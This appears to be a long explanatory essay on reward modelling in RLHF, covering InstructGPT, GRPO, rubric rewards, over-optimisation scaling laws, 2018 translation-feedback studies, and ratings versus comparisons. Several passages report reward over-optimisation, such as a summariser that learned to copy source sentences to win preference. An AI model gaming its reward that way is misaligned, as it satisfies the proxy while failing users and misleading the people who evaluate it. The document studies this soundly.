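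Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of this gain came from supervised training on example answers, but reinforcement learning improved the results further. Labellers who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

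### What has changed since InstructGPT

By 2026 a learned model of human preferences was one of several common sources of reward. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, as the dominant method for training reasoning. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use rubrics. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a rubric divides response quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a program combines the judgements into a single reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) considers rubrics most useful where partial credit, safety or the quality of an explanation matters. It criticises the single score of an RLHF reward model as opaque and prone to over-optimisation. But a rubric reward also depends on a model's judgement,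 so it can contain errors too.

Many systems have also dropped the value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group. If four responses score 5, 4, 4 and 3, their differences from the average are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Scores of −3, −4, −4 and −5 give the same differences, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt cancels exactly in the update.

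Learned reward models remain in use. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains one on 278,496 preference pairs for a summarisation task, then optimises the policy with a variant of GRPO. It puts the KL penalty directly into the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Some developers drop the penalty. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which trains models to write research plans, got better results without it after a certain amount of training, and with it the plans became clearly worse on some criteria as training continued. This was one comparison on one task and used rubric rewards, so it does not establish that the penalty is unnecessary with a learned reward model.

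### The reward model as the direct method

Research on logged feedback has its own name for this approach. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, use the term direct method for fitting a reward function r̂ to the data and then using its predictions in place of real rewards:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y π(y | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, y).

This is the first term of the doubly robust estimator, without the correction from logged rewards. RLHF replaces the sum over all possible responses with a few samples from π and then changes π to increase the estimate.

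A reward model can be fitted to ratings instead of comparisons. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, trained one reward estimator on five-point ratings of translations by minimising squared error, and another on pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry model. They reasoned that predicting rewards is simpler than improving a translation system, and that a trained estimator can provide unlimited feedback.

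The direct method needs no propensities, so it can use responses from a deterministic system or an unknown mixture of models, but errors in the reward model bias its estimates. In the three-response example, the reward model that underrates C puts the new policy's value 0.10 too low, and scoring more responses with the same model won't remove this error. IPS has no such bias, but it needs about 460 logged entries before its typical error falls to 0.10 and it becomes more accurate than the imperfect reward model.

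Dudík and colleagues compared the two methods on nine classification datasets with between 4 and 26 classes, revealing the loss for only one randomly chosen class per item. The direct method, which used a linear model of the losses, was significantly worse on all nine. But these conditions suited IPS unusually well, because it used the exact propensities and no weight could exceed 26, whereas the weights of long responses can be enormous. The experiment shows that a poorly fitting reward model can seriously harm the results, but not that IPS would be better for text.

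A further weakness is that the developer usually fits r̂ without knowing which policy it will have to evaluate. As Dudík, Erhan and colleagues point out, the fit may then be accurate for actions the new policy rarely takes and inaccurate for those it takes often. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on the resulting error. If the prompts come from the same distribution and μ is the policy whose responses people judged, then

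error in the value of π ≤ √(average of w²) · √(average squared error of r̂),

with both averages taken over responses from μ. In the example, the reward model is wrong by 0.2 on a response that μ gives 5% of the time, so its root mean squared error on μ's responses is only 0.045. The average squared weight is 5.4, and its square root is 2.3. The limit is therefore about 0.104, very close to the actual error of 0.10. Fitting a reward model avoids having to calculate importance weights, but the distance they measure still determines how much a small error can grow.

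Optimisation makes the reward model's errors matter more because it favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 1.25 on average. With 10,000 responses, this average rises to about 1.9. A reward model can therefore have large errors on the responses that training selects, even if its errors average zero across all responses.

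### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such selection can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

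They optimised with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and its divergence from the original policy depends only on n. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

With both methods the proxy score rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gold score:

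best-of-n: d (a − b d)

PPO: d (a − b log d).

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes the damage that grows with divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score of 1 at a divergence of 4, or n of about 150. At a divergence of 16, the whole gain is gone. Halving b doubles the highest gold score and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models could be optimised further before the gold score declined. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

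Reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data didn't improve it. The larger of the two policies tested started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both reached their best score at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. Random errors alone do not explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold score. With a standard deviation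 of 1 for the gold scores and 0.5 for the noise, each additional point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by 0.8 points.

The KL penalty did not fix the problem. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same divergence, so the penalty acted much like stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They expect fresh labels to help more. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula for PPO predicts an additional gain of b · d · log k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

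The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model, which was a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies. Its labels had none of the inconsistency of human judgements. The experiment also cannot show what happens when people prefer an answer that only appears to meet their needs.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) indicates that the number of labels still limits what optimisation can achieve with more recent models. The study used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy grew roughly with √(log N), where N is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log N), going from 600 to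 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The result also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, growth with log N fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation, in which the gain grows with the square root of either log N or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where N is the number of comparisons. Moving the policy further than the comparisons justify adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. By this rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons only about doubles the useful divergence. This upper limit on the gain applies to any method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, with or without a reward model, so drawing more responses can't raise it.

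The proof, however, treats the quality of each response as independent of all others, so the policy can only treat a response that nobody compared as average. Real reward models generalise to new responses, which were the only kind they scored in the experiment. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain why the measurements fit it so well. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy or use human labels. Besides best-of-n, they tested only a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates the result of training with a KL penalty.

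## What happened when the same feedback was used both ways?

Two 2018 studies of neural machine translation used logged feedback both to train a policy directly and to train a reward model that scored fresh responses. Kreutzer and colleagues, whose two reward estimators appear in the previous section, recruited raters to judge translations of TED talks. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used star ratings and clicks from eBay's customers. In the TED study, the reward estimator did better than direct learning, though it also had other advantages in that comparison. In the eBay study, neither method learned anything useful from the star ratings.

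### Rating 800 translations

The TED study started from two German–English systems. One was trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs, and the other received further training on 153,000 pairs from TED talks. Kreutzer and colleagues picked 400 sentences for which the two systems' translations were similar in length but very different in quality. Sixteen students fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 to 5. Another 14 compared them in pairs and could also state no preference. No rater saw a reference translation. A quarter of the items appeared twice to test whether each rater was consistent.

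The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| | Single ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, with each rater's scale standardised | 0.28 | – |
| The same, with only the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |
| The same, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
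| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Standardising subtracts a rater's average from each of that rater's scores and divides by the spread of those scores, so that a harsh rater's 3 can count as much as a generous rater's 4. The figures of 0.51 and 0.32 for single ratings also include this step, which doesn't apply to pairs because they have no scale. The difference in self-agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and either kind of label can look more reliable after filtering, depending on the filter.

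### Two weak reward estimators

Kreutzer and colleagues trained the first estimator on ratings that they standardised and averaged for each translation, and the second on the share of raters who preferred each translation in a pair. They tested both on 1,314 new translations by correlating the estimates with the translation edit rate (TER), which is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, divided by the reference's length. The correlation was -0.22 for the estimator trained on ratings and -0.13 for the one trained on pairs. The values are negative because a lower TER is better.

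These values are low. If scores and edit rates were jointly normal, the rating-based estimator would order two randomly chosen translations the same way as TER about 57% of the time, and the pair-based one about 54%, compared with 50% by chance.

Noise in the ratings explains little of this weakness. When the team replaced the human labels with BLEU scores for the same 800 translations, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.13. Keeping only the most consistent raters raised the first estimator's correlation to 0.23 and slightly lowered the second's. The team suspects that the estimators overfitted because they had so few labels.

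### Direct learning against fresh samples

Training started from the general system, which had not been trained on TED talks. For direct learning, the team used the self-normalised objective for deterministic logs, normalising over the current batch. For learning with a reward model, the system drew five translations of each sentence and an estimator scored them, with the running average as the baseline.

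The team drew these samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results. A 60–40 choice between two tokens becomes 69–31, so samples stay closer to the model's most probable translation. This was meant to avoid outputs unlike those the estimator had learned from. A KL penalty has a similar purpose, but it constrains the policy itself, not just the samples drawn from it.

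| Training method | BLEU, simulated feedback | BLEU, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| General system, no further training | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Direct learning from the 800 logged translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Fresh samples, estimator trained on pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Fresh samples, estimator trained on ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Fresh samples, each scored against a reference | 32.5 | – |

All the gains over the general system were statistically significant. With human ratings, fresh sampling gained 1.1 points and direct learning gained 0.5. Supervised training on the TED references reached 34.3, so fresh sampling achieved about 15% of the possible gain. With unlimited accurate scores, it achieved about 75%. In this setting, a shortage of accurate scores was a far greater obstacle than noise in the 800 labels.

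Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that a reward estimator helps a system generalise from few ratings. This is plausible because direct learning changes the probabilities of 800 particular translations, and a network with millions of parameters can fit those without learning much about other sentences. An estimator can apply what it learns about errors to any translation the model samples. However, the two methods also differed in ways other than the use of an estimator.

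### Other differences between the two methods

The estimators also trained on a set of auxiliary scores that direct learning did not use. The general system produced nine candidate translations for each of 10,000 general-domain sentences, and the team scored these 90,000 translations by their BLEU similarity to human references. About four in five training batches came from this auxiliary set. The 800 human-rated translations still had considerable influence because each came up more than 20 times as often as an auxiliary one.

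This matters because BLEU was also the main measure of success. Kreutzer's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020), which covers both studies, explains that the auxiliary scores prevented overfitting and kept the estimator aligned with the BLEU evaluation. The study reports no run with an estimator trained on the auxiliary scores alone, so it cannot show how much of the 1.1 points came from the human ratings. The similar results with human and simulated labels are also less informative because both estimators learned mostly from the same auxiliary batches. Gao and colleagues later trained reward models on small sets of comparisons, and these performed near chance, which also suggests that 800 ratings alone would not have been enough to train a good estimator.

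The methods may also have used different sentences. The log covered 400 German sentences, while the TED training set contained 153,000, and the paper does not specify which ones the model translated when it drew fresh samples. It probably translated more than 400, because reference-based scores produced a 5.5-point gain, which is unlikely with only 400 references. Using additional sentences is a legitimate advantage of a reward estimator, which can score translations of text that nobody has rated. InstructGPT's third stage used unlabelled prompts in the same way. But this benefit is different from learning more from the same sentences.

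Half of the logged translations came from the system already adapted to TED talks. Raising their probability teaches the general system to imitate a better one, whatever the ratings are. Direct learning gained 0.5 points with both human and simulated scores, as one would expect if the gain came from imitation rather than the scores. The study reports no run with shuffled ratings, which could have tested this. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much either method learned from the human ratings.

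### The eBay log

The eBay study included a run with shuffled ratings. Its log came from eBay's production system, which translated English product titles into Spanish. Customers could hover over a title to see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. They left about 148,000 ratings on 69,412 titles, and Kreutzer and colleagues averaged the ratings for titles that had more than one. They wanted to improve a different model, which was trained on 2.7 million general sentence pairs and no product titles. It scored 28.38 BLEU on a test set of 1,000 titles.

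They first tested the methods on simulated feedback. The model translated 62,162 titles, and each translation's BLEU score against a human reference served as its reward. Learning directly from this log raised the test score to 30.19. Shuffling the rewards among the translations brought it back to 28.20, so in this case the gain did depend on the feedback.

The team then added a reward estimator trained on the same log, which scored five fresh translations per title. This combined method, the doubly robust variant for deterministic logs, reached 31.11. A model that received a true BLEU score for every fresh translation reached 31.78. Direct learning achieved about 53% of the gain from fresh scores, and the combined method achieved about 80%.

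This simulation compares the two uses of feedback more cleanly than the TED study does, because the estimator had no auxiliary scores and all the methods used the same titles. The log was also large enough for the estimator to become accurate, with a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and actual scores. But the combined method still used the logged rewards, so it does not test an estimator by itself. The paper also lists a learning rate a thousand times higher for the combined method than for direct learning, and the team chose the settings by tuning.

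The estimator mattered more in a simulation with French–English news. Direct learning had added almost a point to the linear translation system of Lawrence and colleagues on this task, but it did not improve a neural system, which scored 27.55 before training and 27.54 after. With the estimator, the neural system reached 28.20. This supports the earlier doubt about results from a model with only 14 weights.

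### Real stars were no better than shuffled ones

Direct learning from the customers' star ratings scored 28.19, slightly below the original model. Training on shuffled ratings gave the same score, so the ratings had no measurable value for this method.

A closer look at the ratings suggests why. Three bilingual experts, given detailed instructions, rated 1,000 of the titles again. They agreed little with one another (κ = 0.12, where 0 is chance), and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). For example, customers had given one star to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, which the experts rated 4.66 on average. Three other experts judged whether each of 2,000 customer ratings was reasonable. They accepted 42.3%, mostly the high ones. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that customers may have been rating the picture, the product or the purchase, and that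 some ratings may have been malicious.

Learning a reward estimator from these ratings didn't help. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with held-out customer ratings. More than half of the titles had an average of five stars, and an estimator that minimises squared error on such data can do fairly well by predicting nearly the same value for everything. With the combined method, BLEU was essentially unchanged at 28.41, while the edit rate worsened from 57.6 to 64.3. The estimated reward for the translations nevertheless rose by 1.5 points on a scale of 100.

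Kreutzer tested the estimator by damaging the original model's translations, which had an average estimated score of 53.9. Shuffling the words lowered the score by only 0.6 points, although BLEU fell to 4.9. Replacing the translation with the English title raised the score slightly. An empty translation still scored 28.9. She suggests that the log's strong skew towards high ratings made the estimator score translations too highly, and that the lack of exploration may have contributed. A production system rarely shows customers scrambled or empty titles, so the log contained few examples from which the estimator could learn that they are bad. The policy then produced translations for which a high score was little evidence of quality, as in the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues later measured.

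Unreliable ratings are a natural explanation for the failure, given the contrast with the TED study. Simulated feedback of similar volume worked on the same kind of titles, which supports this explanation. But the TED study's success supports it less than it seems to, because the TED estimators also learned from 90,000 BLEU-based scores, while the eBay estimator learned only from stars. The TED raters also knew they were judging translations, and the team averaged several people's scores for each translation. Kreutzer leaves open how the reliability of feedback generally relates to the resulting improvement.

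### The text in the log was worth more than the stars

Kreutzer and colleagues also tried ignoring the ratings and treating the logged translations as correct examples. Ordinary supervised training on all of them raised BLEU from 28.38 to 31.98. A mixed objective that also rewarded the model for producing translations similar to the logged ones did better still. For this reward, the model drew five translations of each title, and BLEU measured their similarity to the logged one.

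| Training method | BLEU | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Direct learning from star ratings | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| The same, with shuffled ratings | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Star ratings with a reward estimator | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Supervised training on all logged translations | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| Mixed objective, all logged translations | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Mixed objective, five-star translations only | 34.35 | 47.99 |
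| Mixed objective, random subset of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |

The last three rows show that the star ratings contributed little. Selecting the five-star translations was no better than selecting the same number at random, and using all the translations gave the highest score, though the BLEU differences among the three were not significant. Because 55% of the random subset also had five stars, the test could only have detected a fairly strong effect. Still, a six-point gain appeared even without the ratings, so they cannot be the cause of it.

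The gain came from the production system's translations, which showed the new model how product titles look in Spanish. These machine translations were almost as good for this purpose as human ones. With the same two objectives, training on 62,162 human references gave 31.72 and 34.79. Retraining a production system on its own unfiltered output shouldn't bring a comparable improvement, because it would have no better system to imitate.

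The rise from 31.98 to 34.47 BLEU also suggests that fresh sampling can help when the reward is dependable, even if no person has judged the translations. Both objectives used the same titles and logged translations, and neither used customer feedback. The mixed objective achieved this gain by scoring the model's own samples. Part of the gain may come from using BLEU as both the reward and the test metric, but the edit rate also fell by about three points.

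### A reward from search queries

Clicks were more useful than star ratings because each click came with a search query. When a customer searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, retrieved matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, the log recorded both the query and the title. Kreutzer and colleagues removed entries whose query had not changed in translation or shared almost no words with the English title. This left 164,065 entries, about 15% of the original collection.

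They assumed that customers want to see the words they typed. In one entry, a customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), and the production system translated "lock" in the title as "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. The translation had one of the customer's two words, so its query recall was 0.5. "Candado" would have raised it to 1. The click only determined which titles entered the training data. The reward came from the query, so a program could calculate it for any translation the model sampled, without a learned estimator.

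The team gave this reward to individual words and combined it with supervised training on the logged titles. Without the supervised part, the model would have learned to produce only query words. Query recall rose from 46% for the original model to 68%, above the production system's 65%. The paper's text reports a 12-point increase, but its table shows 22 points.

Most of the increase again came from the logged text. The mixed objective, which had no access to the queries, reached 63%, so the query reward added about five points. The query reward also lowered the edit rate from 47.9 to 46.9, but according to Kreutzer the difference in BLEU was not significant. Some of the changes were clear improvements, such as translating "drill" as "taladro", the word in the reference translation, instead of "perforadora", a drilling machine. Others were not, such as translating "foundation" as "fundación",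 a charitable foundation, in a title for make-up brushes. Word matching also rewards using the customer's vocabulary even when the rest of the sentence is wrong, and the recall test measures the same thing that training rewarded.

### What carries over to language models

The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that it helps to have a reward that can score unseen responses. In the eBay simulation, using an accurate reward estimator worked better than learning directly from the same log, and the query reward gave a similar result with real customer data. The star ratings show the limit of this approach. An estimator can apply the information in a set of labels to many more responses, but it also passes on the labels' errors and cannot add information they lack.

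The size of the effects does not transfer to current language models. The translation models were recurrent networks with a single layer on the output side, and they were adapting to a kind of text they had not been trained on. A current language model starts from much broader training and might therefore generalise better from a few hundred direct updates. The estimators were small convolutional networks built on word representations, while InstructGPT's reward model started from a language model that had already learned to follow instructions. Better pretraining could therefore help both methods, and the 2018 results do not show which would benefit more.

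The results also don't cover properly weighted logs, because both studies set every propensity to 1. Both studies judged the final translations by automatic comparison with references, without human ratings. This method suits translation better than open-ended conversation, where good answers to the same request can share hardly any words.

In their 2020 review of offline learning, Kreutzer and colleagues still recommend learning a reward estimator first, but they say nobody has yet quantified how much bias it might introduce or how much noise it might remove. To measure either, researchers would have to train both methods on the same human scores and prompts, with no auxiliary labels and a shuffled control for each. People would then have to compare the resulting models' answers, because an automatic score that resembles the training reward would favour whichever method optimised that reward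 harder.

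## Why did the field move to explicit comparison labels?

The 2018 translation studies gave no clear reason to prefer comparisons to ratings. Raters agreed with one another about equally on both, and the ratings produced the better reward estimator. Comparisons still became standard, largely through three papers that appeared between 2017 and 2020, all co-authored by Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The reasons given in those papers were practical: people seemed to compare more consistently than they scored, and careless work was easier to catch in comparisons. Other arguments, such as that a comparison cancels out the prompt's difficulty or makes propensities unnecessary, are better read as later inferences from how the method works.

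### Comparing video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players without access to the true reward. Having people reward every action would have taken far too much human time, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The team therefore trained a reward model on a small number of human judgements. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said whether they preferred one, found them equally good, or could not compare them. Each judgement took three to five seconds, and training with 700 of them nearly matched training with the true reward on the robot tasks.

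Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly for consistency. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks, but they report this as an observation without giving figures.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" did measure a different benefit of comparisons. In one experiment, a program that knew the true reward replaced the human judges and supplied either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the exact totals had no errors and contained more information. The paper says this is likely because the size of the rewards varied widely, which made exact values hard for the reward model to predict. On the Atari games, where the team reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently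 better. This benefit probably doesn't extend to star ratings, because their range is fixed.

The two clips usually began in different situations because the team did not assume it could restart the simulation at a chosen point. Comparisons therefore cannot have been chosen in 2017 to cancel out the difficulty of a shared prompt. The paper mentions the different starting points as a complication.

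### Choosing the best of four

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. A labeller read a passage and four possible responses and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the passage over four responses. This choice shows that the labeller preferred one response to the other three, but not how those three compare. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) criticises early data collection for losing this information. InstructGPT's labellers later gave full rankings, which include the missing comparisons.

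An earlier version of the project asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues concede that a rating can contain more information than a choice, and in their tests with synthetic labels comparisons were only "almost as useful". They dropped ratings because of how labellers behaved. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, so the team had to normalise their scores. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing model's output. And when most scores were 7 or 8, labellers could fool the quality checks by always answering 7, which kept them within a point of a colleague who alternated between 7 and 8. This kind of cheating is easier to detect with comparisons, because a labeller who always picks the first of four shuffled responses agrees with a careful colleague only about a quarter of the time.

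For continuing stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 choices were enough. Evaluators preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive style. Summarisation went less well, and the rate at which two people picked the same response out of four suggests a possible reason.

| | Cheerful continuations | Summaries of Reddit posts |
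|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On summaries, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, so they may have been applying a standard that the researchers did not share. This is only suggestive, because the margins of error are as large as five points and the paper's main text attributes the 38% and 46% agreement rates to researcher–labeller pairs instead. But the trained model's behaviour also suggests a different standard. After 60,000 labels, it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, and the researchers thought the labellers were wrong. The instructions had told labellers to penalise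 inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. OpenAI explains in its account of the project that labellers wanted to work fast, and could do so by picking whichever summary copied the text.

The timing of the labels made such problems hard to catch. While the policy was training, the team collected labels and retrained the reward model 19 times. By the time the quality checks exposed a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices. The checks also relied on test questions built from the original model's output, and these questions looked less and less like the real ones as the policy changed. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they should collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained on it.

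### Batches and closely managed labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, carried out this plan on Reddit posts with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They sent labellers large batches of summary pairs and retrained on all the labels gathered so far. They justify using comparisons in a single footnote, citing a 2019 study of dialogue evaluation. They put most of their effort into the labellers.

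During paid training, new labellers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down how they interpreted each one without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then rated their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale. To track agreement, the researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. They also ran a chat room and office hours, discussed disagreements in video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

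On pairs of summaries from a supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because chance agreement is 50% for pairs but 25% for the four-way choices used then. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among researchers hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.46, while agreement between researchers and labellers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Summaries were apparently as hard to judge as before, but labellers now judged them much as the researchers did. The comparison is rough because the later study excluded pairs on which anyone was indifferent and used summaries from a different model.

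Collecting about 65,000 comparisons of this quality took thousands of hours of labelling. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Reward models were more accurate when the training data included low-confidence labels, and leaving out the labellers with poor agreement didn't help.

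Evaluators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparison labels to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the rate was 43%. The researchers found direct comparison difficult for news articles, where some models wrote summaries about half as long as others, so they went back to ratings on a seven-point scale.

### Which benefits come from comparing?

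Several advantages that people credit to comparisons come from other features of the same procedure. A simple model of a rating helps to separate them. Suppose a rater gives response y to prompt x the score

s = q(x, y) + d(x) + b + e,

where q is the quality of the response relative to other answers to the same prompt, d is how satisfying answers to that prompt tend to be, b is the rater's leniency and e is random error. If one rater scores two responses to one prompt, d and b are the same in both scores, and subtracting removes them:

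s₁ − s₂ = q₁ − q₂ + e₁ − e₂.

Suppose d, b and e have standard deviations of 1, 0.7 and 0.5. The noise in the difference between two scores then has a variance of about 3.5 if the scores come from different users on different prompts, and 0.5 if they come from the same rater on the same prompt.

The cancellation requires two responses to the same prompt, but one person can rate them separately instead of comparing them. If a log has only one response per prompt, asking users a different question would not help. A reward model trained on single ratings can partly compensate because it takes the prompt as input and can learn d from it, though this uses up some of the data. It can't learn a rater's leniency if the log doesn't identify the rater.

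Real raters also differ in ways that subtraction does not remove, such as how much of the scale they use. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measured this for aesthetic judgements on a five-point scale. Raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. When raters compared pairs instead, their individual rankings were closer to the group's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Comparisons reduce the problem but do not remove it, since some raters never declared a tie and one did so in about a quarter of cases. Standardising each rater's scores is an alternative when each person has rated many items, but it does not work for a customer who leaves a single star rating.

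Whether comparisons are easier depends on the items. A few seconds were enough to compare two short clips, but Kreutzer and colleagues point out that choosing reliably between two texts that differ by a few words can be hard or even impossible. The number of judgements also matters. Rating k responses takes k judgements, while comparing every pair takes k(k − 1)/2, so five responses need five ratings or ten comparisons. *RewardAnything* (2025) lists the number of comparisons among its objections to pairwise methods. Ranking all the responses at once is a compromise, if labellers can keep them all in mind.

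Developers can train, test and dismiss paid labellers, but not users. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues selected labellers partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own and how well they spotted sensitive content. But paid labellers can also give ratings, and users can give comparisons, as they do on LM Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' choices between two answers. The failed eBay star ratings differed from the feedback in OpenAI's studies in both the format and the people giving it, so we can infer little from the contrast about the effect of either. Comparisons help with supervision mainly in the way Ziegler and colleagues described, by making lazy answers easier to detect.

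Developers who collect comparisons also need neither propensities nor a deployed product, but neither advantage comes from the comparisons themselves. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, could pair summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. The direct method needs no propensities whether it learns from comparisons or ratings, and developers can do without a deployed product by paying people to judge texts that no user requested.

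### An assumption without a test

In their review of offline learning, Kreutzer and colleagues criticized "blanket statements" about the advantages of comparisons, naming the work of Christiano, Ziegler and Stiennon. They objected that nobody had evaluated how reliable the labels were. The objection is only partly right, because Ziegler and Stiennon both published agreement rates. But neither published rates for ratings of the same texts, so readers could not tell whether comparisons were the better choice.

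The agreement figures that the review cites from the TED study follow different filtering steps, so they do not settle the matter in favour of ratings. The review's more lasting argument is that a rating places a response on an absolute scale, whereas the preferred response in a pair may still be bad. If two answers to a medical question both contain invented facts, a reward model trained only on comparisons learns which invention people prefer but gets no direct evidence that both answers should score badly. It can infer this only if labellers have compared similar answers with sound ones.

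A comparison also doesn't show how strongly someone feels, which matters when users differ. Suppose 60% of users prefer model A with a score gap of 2, and the other 40% prefer model B with a gap of 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 53% of all comparisons, yet B's average score is 0.8 higher. To detect this, a developer would need several comparisons from the same user on the same kind of task. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many, and notes that a platform with many comparisons overall may still struggle to get repeated ones from any one person.

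### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Two studies of language models have since collected both kinds of label for the same responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had the model Alpaca-7B write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs. People did the same for a smaller sample. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, counting a response rated 5 as preferred to one rated 4, and checked these against the direct comparisons. The two sets disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs that people judged and on 59.4% of 42,000 that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

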